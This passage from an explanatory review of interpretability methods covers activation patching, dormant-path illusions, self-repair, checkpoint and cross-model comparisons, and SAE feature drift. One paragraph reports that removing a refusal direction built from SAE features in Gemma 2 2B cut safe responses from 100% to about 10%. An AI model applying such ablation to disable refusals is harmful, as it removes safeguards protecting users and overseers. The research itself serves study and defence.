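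Swapping the activation for "bank" before the first layer changes nothing, because the token is the same in both sentences. The early-layer matches of 23% to 34% may only be the overlap between the two unpatched predictions, since the researchers chose pairs whose overlap was below 40%.

The middle layers are more informative because the rise there shows roughly when the vector at the word contains the context needed for the next prediction. But this context includes more than the word's meaning. For example, "book" is a noun in "Please read my book" and a verb in "Please help me book", which affects what can follow. A useful control would be to swap vectors between sentences that use a word in the same sense. If those swaps changed the prediction as much, the effect would come from the context in general.

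### A patch can open a dormant path

Patching along a single direction avoids copying the whole activation, but it can change the answer through a path the model does not normally use. For example, suppose an activation has three numbers, (a, b, c), and the network outputs b + c. The activation is (2, 0, 1) in the source run and (0, 0, 0) in the target run, so the outputs are 1 and 0. Since b is zero in both runs, the difference in output comes entirely from c.

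Suppose we replace the target activation's component along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the source's, as in the search for the switch between prompt and prior knowledge. The source's component along v is 2/√2 = √2, and the target's is 0. The patched activation is therefore √2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 1, 0), and the output is 1 + 0 = 1. The recovery score is 1 even though c, the only number the network normally uses to distinguish the two inputs, has not changed.

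Patching along v changes the output because v combines a and b. The number a differs between the runs but is disconnected from the output. The number b is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is the same in both runs. The difference in a determines how far the patch moves the activation along v, and that movement also changes b. Patching a alone gives (2, 0, 0) and patching b alone gives (0, 0, 0), both with an output of 0.

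Reversing the patch does not reveal the problem. Copying the target's component along v into the source run gives (2, 0, 1) − (1, 1, 0) = (1, −1, 1), whose output is 0. The direction v therefore appears both sufficient and necessary.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described this effect and argued that it is common in feed-forward layers. Each feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 neuron activations and then compresses them into 768 numbers. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions cannot affect the layer's output, so there can be many disconnected directions along which activations differ between prompts. Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to change the output, can combine one of these disconnected directions with a dormant one.

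They tested this in GPT-2 Small on the task with John and Mary, where the right answer is the name that is not repeated. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to select the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 made no significant contribution.

Makelov and colleagues patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the names at the start. Copying the signal should make the model choose the wrong name. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. At 100%, the two names are equally likely. They applied all patches at the last token in layer 8.

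| What they copied | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the feed-forward activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

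Copying the whole feed-forward activation slightly favoured the right name, but copying one direction within it nearly halved the logit difference. The same thing happens with the numbers a and b. Copying both gives (2, 0, 0) and has no effect, but copying only the component along v has the full effect.

Patching the feed-forward direction lost most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect after the same operation, and they regard it as a real representation of the order of the names. They think patches to the residual stream are less likely to mislead in this way.

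### The dispute over the feed-forward direction

Makelov and colleagues call the result for the feed-forward direction an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject this description in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

They argue that the test for an illusion also rejects directions that a network really uses. In the example above, the network uses the direction (0, 0, 1). This splits into a disconnected part, (0, −½, ½), whose entries cancel in the sum b + c, and a remainder, (0, ½, ½). If v is the remainder, v · (2, 0, 1) is ½, so the patched activation is ½ × (0, ½, ½) = (0, ¼, ¼) and the output is ½. Removing the disconnected part therefore halves the direction's effect. For a similar network from Makelov and colleagues' paper, Wu and colleagues calculated a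 loss of 80%.

This loss depends on the length of the remainder, which is less than 1. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remainder to length 1 before patching, and the genuine direction then keeps its full effect. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also keeps its full effect, because its remainder points along (0, 1, 1) too. The rescaled test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions when the output is a single number. It can distinguish directions better in GPT-2, where a feed-forward layer outputs 768 numbers, but passing the test does not prove that the model uses a direction.

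Wu and colleagues also object that the feed-forward direction changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A large percentage reduction in logit difference can be trivial, since lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the logit difference. In GPT-2, however, the right name started with average odds of about 33 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7% would lower them to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

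In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction to replace one fact with another in GPT-2 XL. Wu and colleagues also object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may have learned only to insert the source run's answer. They expect that many directions could do this, and that most would fail on other facts. This is a good reason to give the factual experiment less weight, but Wu and colleagues do not make the same objection to the experiment with names.

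The main disagreement is about what counts as a path the model uses. a and b can also be described as carrying the signal twice, with opposite signs. The source activation has a component of √2 along both (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. The first component adds 1 to the output and the second subtracts 1, so the network computes 1 − 1 + 1. On this description, the patch copies a signal that was already present, without the opposite signal that normally cancels it. Wu and colleagues consider this a fact about the network that interpretability methods should be able to reveal.

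Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between the two descriptions is arbitrary in such a small network. But they find it implausible that a large model would contain a cancelling pair in nearly every feed-forward layer that sits between two communicating components. Patching cannot show which description is right, because both predict the same output.

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, the best direction in the feed-forward activations changed the answer in about 4% of cases, compared with 70% for the best direction in the residual stream. They also found that the signal arises mainly in the attention part of layer 8. The more important point for locating a learned prior is that a and b together add nothing to the output in an ordinary run. In their 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise treat the dormant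 path as a case where a successful edit fails to identify the model's normal mechanism.

### Activations outside the normal range

In the patched activation (1, 1, 0), b is 1, although it is 0 in both ordinary runs. Later layers receive an input that no prompt would give them, so their response may be weak evidence of how they normally work. Makelov and colleagues saw a similar change in GPT-2. After they patched along the misleading direction, the feed-forward output strongly separated the two orders of the names, but in the opposite direction from normal.

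Strong interventions are more likely to cause this. Van Koevering and Field also added a direction for gender-associated wording to the activations at layer 5. At a strength of 15, the model wrote hesitant, hedged text. At 30, it only repeated words such as "you", and at −15 its output had formatting errors. Multiplying the activations in the study of clinical prompts carries the same risk, even though it hardly changed the quality of the text.

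A copied activation can create an unusual combination even at its normal strength. By layer 15, the last token may already have received information about "mechanic" from the profession's position. If a patch then inserts "nurse" at that position, later attention layers also bring information about a nurse to the last token, creating a conflict that no ordinary sentence produces. Heimersheim and Nanda still prefer copying activations to setting them to zero, because copied values tend to stay closer to the normal range.

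Researchers can measure how much of an effect comes from the intervention itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing the intervention with edits of the same size and checking outputs that should not change. As another control, researchers can insert the activation at "mechanic" from a different sentence about a mechanic. If this also changes the preference between "he" and "she", the patch is transferring more than the profession, or disturbing the run.

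### Compensation by later layers

When backup heads compensate, as in the task with John and Mary, researchers call it self-repair or the Hydra effect.

Because backup heads can compensate for a removed head, removing one that normally adds 1 to the logit difference may lower the difference by only 0.3. To measure the head's direct contribution, a researcher can store the backup heads' outputs from the ordinary run and keep them fixed while removing the head, in which case the logit difference falls by 1.

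The drop of 0.3 measures how much the behaviour depends on having this head, while the drop of 1 measures the head's direct contribution when nothing is disabled. The direct contribution is closer to causal use, but holding later components fixed also blocks any influence the head normally has through them, so researchers should report both figures.

Self-repair also means that a component that affects the answer in an altered run may do little in an ordinary one. If a researcher disables the main head and then finds that a backup head determines the answer, this shows what the model can do without the main head, but not that the backup head normally determines the answer.

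### Localisation and editing

Many researchers check a location by editing the model there. If patching suggests that layer 15 holds an association, they change that layer's weights or activations and see whether the answer changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* argues that this check is incomplete. A successful edit at layer 15 does not show that layer 15 is the only or best layer to edit, or that edits work better where the patching effect is stronger. Testing those claims requires editing other layers too, and in that study the patching results did not predict which layers were best to edit.

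Makelov and colleagues later proposed a mechanism for this result. A feed-forward layer produces its output by multiplying its neuron activations h by a matrix W. A patch along v therefore adds a multiple of Wv to the output. A common way to edit a fact is a rank-one edit, which adds to W a matrix built from two vectors p and q:

W′ = W + p qᵀ

The edit adds (q · h) p to the layer's output. If p points along Wv and q · h has the right size, the edit has the same effect on that prompt as the patch. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant path in a layer that does not store the fact, which would explain why edits work at layers where tracing finds little.

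The algebra shows that this can happen, but not how often. The evidence from real models comes from the factual experiment, which Wu and colleagues criticise because it tests directions on the same facts used to train them. An edit can also work without a dormant path, by overriding information from another layer.

Lamsiyah and colleagues now treat control and explanation as claims that need separate evidence. A feature can help change a model's answers even if the explanation of how it works is wrong. Changing the answers may be enough for an engineer who only wants to remove a bias.

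### When a patch has no effect

A patch may fail because the researcher copied the wrong position for that layer, such as the last token before attention has brought the association there. The association may also be present in a form that the patch cannot move. Wu and colleagues trained one direction across the 16 tokens before the last one at layer 7, just before the layer where the name-order signal mainly appears. Patching along it changed the answer in only 3% of cases, and they concluded that information about name order is not distributed across these tokens. But the tokens include the names, and swapping all their activations before the first layer would swap the two prompts, so the information must be there in some form. The result shows only that they could not transfer it with a single direction at layer 7.

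A patch may also fail because many components each carry a small part of the information. In the same study, patching along a direction in any single attention head of layer 8 changed no answers, although patching along a direction in the layer's combined attention output changed about 48% of them. Even patching both of the heads that earlier research had identified as important changed fewer than 20%.

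Counting changed answers may explain part of this apparent absence, since a head could shift the logit difference without reversing the preference. The trained feed-forward direction, for example, reduced the logit difference by almost half but rarely changed the answer. Researchers can also miss redundant components when they disrupt them one at a time.

If patching SAE features fails, the missing signal may be in the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. In the "nurse" example, copying only the features would leave out that part's contribution of 1.4 to the logit difference. This may be why editing features did not switch the output language of Gemma 3 4B, while copying the full activation did. An inactive feature also does not show that the information is absent, because a more specific feature may have absorbed it.

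A failed patch is more informative when the researcher starts with a patch that is certain to work and then narrows it to fewer positions, components or directions. Copying every position is a suitable start because it must reproduce the source run. Suppose copying the residual stream at "nurse" raises the score of "she", but copying the SAE's "female" feature there does not. This shows that the layer and position were useful, but that the feature alone does not produce the effect. Reporting the change in logit difference with its uncertainty would also show how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

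### Tests that narrow the gap

Better source prompts can separate the association from the other information in the activation. A researcher could use "nurse", "receptionist" and "nanny", which share an association with women but not a workplace, and "surgeon", which shares a workplace with "nurse". The researcher would first check how the model continues a neutral sentence about each, then copy their activations into the "mechanic" run. If the model favours "she" with each of the first three patches but not with the "surgeon" patch, the workplace probably doesn't explain the result.

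Heimersheim and Nanda use the task with John and Mary to show how much the choice of contrasting prompts matters. Replacing the names but keeping the sentence structure reveals where the model represents the names themselves. Swapping the order of the two names while still repeating the same one changes only the position of the repeated name relative to the other. No single pair of prompts can separate all the properties involved.

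Patching in both directions guards against the errors that redundancy causes, but it cannot show which route an effect takes. Path patching can help. An ordinary patch changes the input of every later component that reads the altered activation. In path patching, the researcher gives the altered value to one chosen component and lets the others receive their ordinary inputs.

Suppose head A affects the answer and a later head B takes A's output as input. A might act only through B, or it might act directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. An ordinary patch of A can have the same effect in both cases. If the researcher lets A's altered output reach the final logits but not B, an effect remains only if A acts directly. To study the gender a model associates with a profession, the researcher could pass the "nurse" activation only to the attention heads that send information to the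 last token's position. A successful patch would be evidence that the information travels by that route, and the researcher could then disrupt all the other routes to test whether this one is enough.

Researchers can test whether the model normally uses a component by removing it from ordinary runs. In the network with the output b + c, setting both a and b to zero in the source run leaves (0, 0, 1), and the output is still 1. Setting c to zero lowers the output to 0, which correctly identifies c as the component in use. Removing only the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 would wrongly suggest that the network depends on that direction. Researchers should therefore test the whole component as well as the direction within it. If the direction has an effect but the whole component does not, a dormant path is a likely explanation.

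Measuring the direction in unaltered runs is a weaker test. In the network, the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 is √2 when the output is 1 and 0 when the output is 0, so it predicts the output perfectly without causing it. So the correlation of 0.908 for the direction that controls whether Llama follows the prompt is compatible with a dormant path. But that direction is in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider such paths less likely.

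Finally, a direction should work on prompts not used to find it. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others, which guards against directions that only insert a particular answer. New prompts would not reveal the dormant path in the small network, because the patch works equally well for any source of the form (2x, 0, x). Testing on new prompts is more useful when combined with removing the direction. If a direction carries the gender association of professions, removing it from ordinary sentences about unseen professions should bring the logit difference between "she" and "he" closer to its value for professions the model treats as neutral, while leaving unrelated predictions unchanged.

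## Comparing checkpoints: what training changed and where

Most of the experiments so far used a model's final weights. With checkpoints from earlier in training, researchers can repeat a probe or an intervention on each checkpoint to see when an association becomes readable and when it starts to affect the answer. They can also run two checkpoints on the same prompt and copy activations from one to the other.

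Patching activations between checkpoints on the same prompt transfers only what training changed, so it can reveal priors that patching between prompts misses. For example, if a component of the base model makes 30 more likely on every counting prompt and fine-tuning removed this effect, copying the component's output from the base model into the fine-tuned one would restore it.

Both comparisons depend on correctly labelled files. Xun compared the weight files for the Pythia models and found a widely copied version of Pythia-2.8B in which checkpoints with different labels contained identical weights. Any measurement would give the same result at each of those checkpoints, as if training had changed nothing.

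### When a variable becomes readable and when it has an effect

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun studied Pythia models of six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. The models performed four types of task. In one, the correct answer competed with a learned prior. The others tested a simple contrast in answer format, distracting cues, and interference from related but wrong material. Xun fixed the measures and decision rules before collecting the results.

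At each checkpoint, there were three measures:

- Internal readability: the AUROC of a linear probe on the residual stream at one chosen site.
- Behavioural readability: the AUROC of the model's own answer score, which is the logit of the designated answer minus the highest other logit.
- Causal effect: the change in the answer score after adding the probe's direction, with length 1, to the activation.

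As a control for the third measure, Xun added random directions of the same length at the same site:

z = (effect of probe direction − average effect of random directions) / standard deviation of random effects

The probes scored at least 0.99 at every size from the first checkpoint. The models' own answers improved much later. In the 12-billion-parameter model, behavioural readability rose from 0.52 to 0.91, passing 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. The causal effect had a z between −2 and 2, which Xun treated as no effect, in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint.

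Five of the 48 results fell outside this range, compared with about two expected by chance. Four of the five were negative and came from the first 2,000 steps, so pushing towards the answer made the model less likely to give it. The only positive one, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000, and Xun accepts that it may be noise. The largest effect across all 48 results was 0.016 logits, about half the typical effect of a random push in that model.

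No model had a significant causal effect at the last checkpoint, although the word "lagged" suggests that the effect arrives eventually. The study therefore cannot give the length of the lag in training steps. Xun also reports that internal readability came first in all 11 cases where the order could be compared, but this is weak evidence because the analysis selected cases whose milestones occurred in the expected order.

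The near-perfect probes at step 1,000 may partly reflect the wording of the prompts. The earliest checkpoint had already had some training, so the study lacks an untrained baseline. The null results for steering are hard to generalise. Arora and colleagues found large effects for probe directions in fully trained Pythia models, but they used tasks that require the property and swapped components between sentences instead of adding a fixed vector.

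The size of that vector relative to the activation also changed during training. In the largest model, the activation's typical component along the probe direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16. A push of length 1 was therefore 26 times the typical component at the first checkpoint and less than half of it at the last. Xun also found no effect at other strengths, so the push was probably not just too weak. Xun interprets the growth as a sign that the model represents the variable increasingly strongly without this affecting its output. Xun supports this by reporting that the effect was at most 0.11% of the component's size in the three largest models, but that figure adds little evidence because the ratio falls whenever the component grows and the effect stays near zero.

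Larger models were harder to steer away from their learned prior, but the 95% confidence interval for the slope (0.0006 to 0.291) barely excluded zero. A replication with two sizes of OLMo 2 gave weaker results in the same direction, which counts as weak support under Xun's own rules.

### What post-training changed in the judgement of texts

In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock tested whether post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, changes what the model represents or how it uses those representations to answer. Six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The texts were 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

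The measure was sensitivity, written d′:

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.5 gives a sensitivity of 0, and an AUROC of 0.76 gives about 1. A general preference for answering "human" does not affect sensitivity, because it shifts every text's score equally. A negative value means the model tends to score human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

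Linear probes separated the two classes well, with a median sensitivity of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well, which means much of this information is on the surface of the text. The models' own answers were often near or below chance. Post-training lowered the sensitivity of these answers in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average.

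Post-training also changed how the models used a prior stated in the prompt. Laubrock told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Going from 20% to 80% should change the prior term in the equation for a choice between two answers by ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 2.77. The base models' answers shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40, which fits the earlier finding that models without instruction tuning largely ignored a stated coin bias. After post-training, the answers of five of the six models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of the increase is because post-trained models gave more extreme scores in general.

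### Text positions and later positions

To find when the change happened, Laubrock used OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, two 32-layer models with public checkpoints after each stage of post-training. On textbook summaries, both models' sensitivity fell during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. It fell from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2 and from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus, and changed little in later stages.

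Copying the activations at every position from one checkpoint into another creates a hybrid with the source's lower layers and the target's upper layers, rather than reproducing the source run. This technique is called model stitching. The hybrids show that the early layers' weights can carry the change in sensitivity. Apertus with its first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one had a sensitivity of 0.59, at least as good as the base model's. In OLMo 2, giving the base model the first 6 fine-tuned layers was enough to lower its sensitivity to −0.48. If fine-tuning had changed only the last steps before the answer, the upper layers would have determined the hybrids' sensitivity. Some hybrids scored outside the range of the two original checkpoints, so the exact values need caution.

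Laubrock next exchanged activations at only some positions. The prompt gave the text first, then the question and a cue for the answer. In OLMo 2, exchanging the activations of the text did not transfer the difference at any of the 12 layers tested. The base model stayed between −0.17 and −0.05 with the fine-tuned model's text activations, and the fine-tuned model stayed between −0.61 and −0.44 with the base model's. Exchanging the activations after the text did transfer the difference from about layer 12 onward. At layer 12, this exchange lowered the base model to −0.50, the fine-tuned model's own level.

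This points to a change in readout, meaning how later positions extract information from the text and turn it into an answer. The fine-tuned model's activations for the text did not make the base model worse, and the base model's did not help the fine-tuned one. Both should have happened if fine-tuning had damaged the representation of the text. The activations that made a difference were at the positions that collect information from the text.

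The probe results support this interpretation. In all six model families, probes trained on the base model worked almost as well on the post-trained model at the text positions, with an average drop in sensitivity of at most 0.15. At the last token, the average drop reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

In any layer map, earlier positions inevitably have no effect in the final layers, so the more informative result is that the text had no effect in the lower and middle layers either. But each test exchanged the text activations at only one layer, after later positions had already received information from the target's own text activations in the layers below. Exchanging the text activations at all lower layers at once would be a stricter test. The difference between the two OLMo 2 checkpoints is also small, since the base model was already slightly below chance.

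In Apertus, by contrast, patching the fine-tuned model's text activations into the base model transferred 22% to 46% of the difference at layers 2 to 12, and none from layer 14 onward. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed both the representation of the text and its readout. Laubrock leaves open whether the change in the text representation is specific to authorship. In both models, activations from the instruction before the text also transferred part of the difference in the lower layers.

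The pattern reversed in a second task, in which the models judged statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes at the last token separated true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model. The sensitivity of the base models' answers was 0.80 in OLMo 2 and −0.88 in Apertus, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 3.36 and 4.54 (the maximum), respectively. In both base models, a probe trained on statements without "not" ranked negated ones in the wrong order. It seems to have detected the learned association between city and country, regardless of the negation.

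The table shows how much of the difference between the checkpoints appeared in the base model after patching in only the fine-tuned model's activations for the text or statement.

| Model | Authorship | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | No transfer at any layer | Up to 82%, at layer 12 |
| Apertus | 22–46%, at layers 2 to 12 | Up to 23%, at layers 12 and 14 |

In OLMo 2, fine-tuning changed how the model represents a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could use the improved representation. The effect was almost as large (75%) when the statement came before the question, so the model did not need the question in context when it processed the statement. Whether fine-tuning changes the representation or the readout therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and the OLMo 2 result for authorship does not support a general rule.

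### Late changes that depend on earlier layers

Stitching can also test whether a change in the late layers works by itself. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, introduced a method called first-divergence cross-patching. A base model and a fine-tuned version continue the same prompt until they first prefer different tokens. At that point, Zhou combines the early layers of either model with the late layers of either one, which gives four runs. Let Y be the logit of the fine-tuned model's token minus the logit of the base model's token:

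effect after base layers = Y(base early, tuned late) − Y(base early, base late)

effect after tuned layers = Y(tuned early, tuned late) − Y(tuned early, base late)

interaction = effect after tuned layers − effect after base layers

A positive interaction means that the fine-tuned late layers have a larger effect after early layers from the same fine-tuning than after base ones, and an interaction near zero means that their effect is about the same after either. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned late layers added an average of 0.76 logits after base early layers and 2.44 after tuned ones. The average interaction was therefore 1.68 logits, and it was positive in all five pairs.

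The size of a late effect does not predict this dependence. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics, the late layers added 3.43 logits on mathematical prompts when they followed the base model's earlier layers and 3.28 when they followed OpenMath2's own. Across seven fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, all tested on the same 1,400 prompts, the interaction ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to 2.20 for the final version of Tulu 3, a general assistant.

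A mismatch between layers that were not trained together could by itself weaken the hybrids and produce a positive interaction. The OpenMath2 result makes this less likely as a general explanation. Rotating one model's activations to align better with the other's also barely changed the average (1.609 before and 1.615 after). However, the method selects points of disagreement by design, and the interaction was 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements.

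The extra runs can show whether a late layer creates a learned prior on its own. If a fine-tuned model's late layers favour 30 only when they follow that model's own early layers, locating the effect in the late layers describes only part of the computation. Zhou's method cannot identify which earlier component matters, because it exchanges activations at every position together.

### Existing features in new contexts

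Swapping activations between two checkpoints shows where they differ, but not how. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to test whether instruction tuning creates new features or changes when existing ones are active. They trained SAEs on three layers of each of six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied them to the instruction-tuned versions.

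The SAEs transferred fairly well. The share of variance they failed to reconstruct rose by about 5 points when the text changed from web pages to conversations, and by another 2 to 3 points when the activations came from the tuned model.

This could simply mean that tuning leaves most activations unchanged. The researchers therefore selected tokens where the base and tuned activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which was 13% to 17% of tokens depending on depth. On these, they computed:

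overlap = features active in both models / features active in either model

The overlap was between 0.1 and 0.5. Since the SAEs kept 100 features per token, this corresponds to 18 to 67 shared features. The reconstructions were closer to the tuned activations than the base activations were. Galichin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly activates existing features in different contexts, which they call feature drift.

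In an experiment on refusals in Gemma 2 2B, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests gave a direction that controls whether the tuned model refuses. A combination of the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the tuned model approximates this direction. Removing the approximation from the tuned model's activations lowered the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the original direction did. Removing an approximation built from the 64 features selected in the base model lowered the share only to about 70%. The two sets had only 5 features in common.

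The experiment shows that existing features are enough to control much of the refusal behaviour. This agrees with Ferrando and colleagues' result that features from a base model's SAE affect when the tuned model declines to answer. But an SAE trained on the base model can express a change only through that model's features, so anything new is left in the remainder. The approximation had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, and SAEs trained on the tuned models reconstructed their activations better. New features may therefore exist alongside the old ones. The test used only tokens where the activations differed, which makes the low overlap less surprising.

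### Moving features between different models

Checkpoints of one model mostly share the same directions, which is why researchers can exchange activations directly. Models trained separately do not, and often have activations of different lengths, so researchers first need a map between them. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted one of the form

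mapped activation = P h + b

for pairs of different sizes from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They chose the matrix P and the constant vector b to minimise the squared distance to the other model's activation on the same text.

A probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on mapped activations from Pythia-160M as one trained on the larger model. Directions that change the output language also transferred between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, well for some languages and poorly for others. Whole SAEs transferred less well. In Gemma, transfer raised the unexplained share of variance from 0.21 to 0.42, though starting a new SAE from the transferred one saved computation in the smaller models.

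*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) seems to contradict this. Zhang and Xin fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M's activations to Pythia-410M's, and the mapped activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's own. They then inserted the mapped activations into the larger model while it answered 396 questions that required several steps of reasoning.

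| Insertion into Pythia-410M | Responses containing the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Small amount added | 9.3% |
| Activation replaced | 0.3% |
| Activation replaced, at normal length | 0.8% |
| Model's own activation reinserted | 8.8% |

Adding the mapped vectors produced a small gain that was within the margin of error. Replacing activations with them destroyed the answers, even after Zhang and Xin corrected the vectors' length. The vectors had been about 80 times too short because Zhang and Xin fitted the map to activations scaled to length 1.

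The two studies tested different things. A probe uses one direction and ignores errors at right angles to it, while the later layers of a model take in the whole vector. At a cosine similarity of 0.97, the part of a vector perpendicular to its target is still √(1 − 0.97²) = 0.24 of its length. Chen and colleagues also found that replacing whole activations in Gemma 2 9B with ones mapped from the 2B model raised the prediction loss from 2.36 to 3.28, above the 2B model's own 2.52.

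The larger model also had little to gain in the reasoning test. It had already read the full question, so the smaller model's activations contained no new information about it, and its accuracy was below 10% to begin with. The destructive replacements are therefore more informative than the lack of improvement. A researcher can use a fitted map to choose where to look for a learned association in a second model, but still has to test the effect there.

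### Training in a known association

In the studies above, researchers have to infer what training taught the model. They can partly avoid this by training an association into the model themselves, so that they know the cue and the intended answer in advance.

Zhou did this with invented codes. Two sets of fine-tuned models learned to answer in plain text, in JSON, in XML or in reverse. One set received ordinary instructions, and the other received codes such as "::DAX::", which meant nothing to the base model. Both sets had the same questions and target answers, and learned to follow the requested format at least 99.8% of the time.

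Learning the codes increased the interaction between early and late layers by 5.56 logits in Qwen3 4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with the ordinary instructions. The difference was positive in all six repetitions. This would be expected if the base model's early layers already interpret "answer in JSON" but have to learn what the code means. The absolute values were less consistent, and two of the three Llama models trained on codes still had a negative interaction. Cross-patching can therefore detect the difference between a new and a familiar cue, but this experiment did not locate the association at a particular layer or token.

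Laubrock trained the OLMo 2 base model to associate properties of a text with the answer "AI". The training data were 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 judgements of German news articles. In one version, the judgements were labelled correctly. In another, the labels followed a stereotype, so the more formal half of the human articles and the more formal half of the AI articles were labelled "AI". One control used random labels, and the other used an unrelated question about the article's topic. The table shows sensitivity to true authorship, averaged over three repetitions.

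| Test texts | No judgements | Correct labels | Formality labels | Random labels | Topic question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New news articles | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training OLMo 2 with correct labels greatly improved its judgement of news and textbook summaries, but made its judgement of chats worse than chance. Probes on the original base model help explain this. After the training, OLMo 2's answers to the chats followed a news probe fitted beforehand, so the probe had found information that the model's answers reflected only later. In several other models, a probe trained on newspaper segments had also ranked the chats the wrong way round, so properties that mark AI texts in news can mark human texts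 in chats. Probe results at the text positions changed little, which again suggests that training changed the readout.

The formality labels allow a more specific prediction. AI texts were more formal than human ones among the textbook summaries and less formal among the newspaper segments and chats, so a model that had learned to associate formality with AI should score above zero on the summaries and below zero on the other two test sets. The scores followed this pattern, but compared with random labels, only the difference on the summaries was statistically reliable. The more formal half also contained more short texts and more texts from one of the two AI generators, so the model may have learned those cues as well.

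Neither experiment used SAE features, and Laubrock did not patch activations between the newly trained models. A direct next test would exchange activations between the model trained on formality labels and the one trained on random labels, separately at the text and the question. If only the question's activations transferred the preference for calling formal texts "AI", the training would have changed how the model uses formality and left its representation of the text largely intact.
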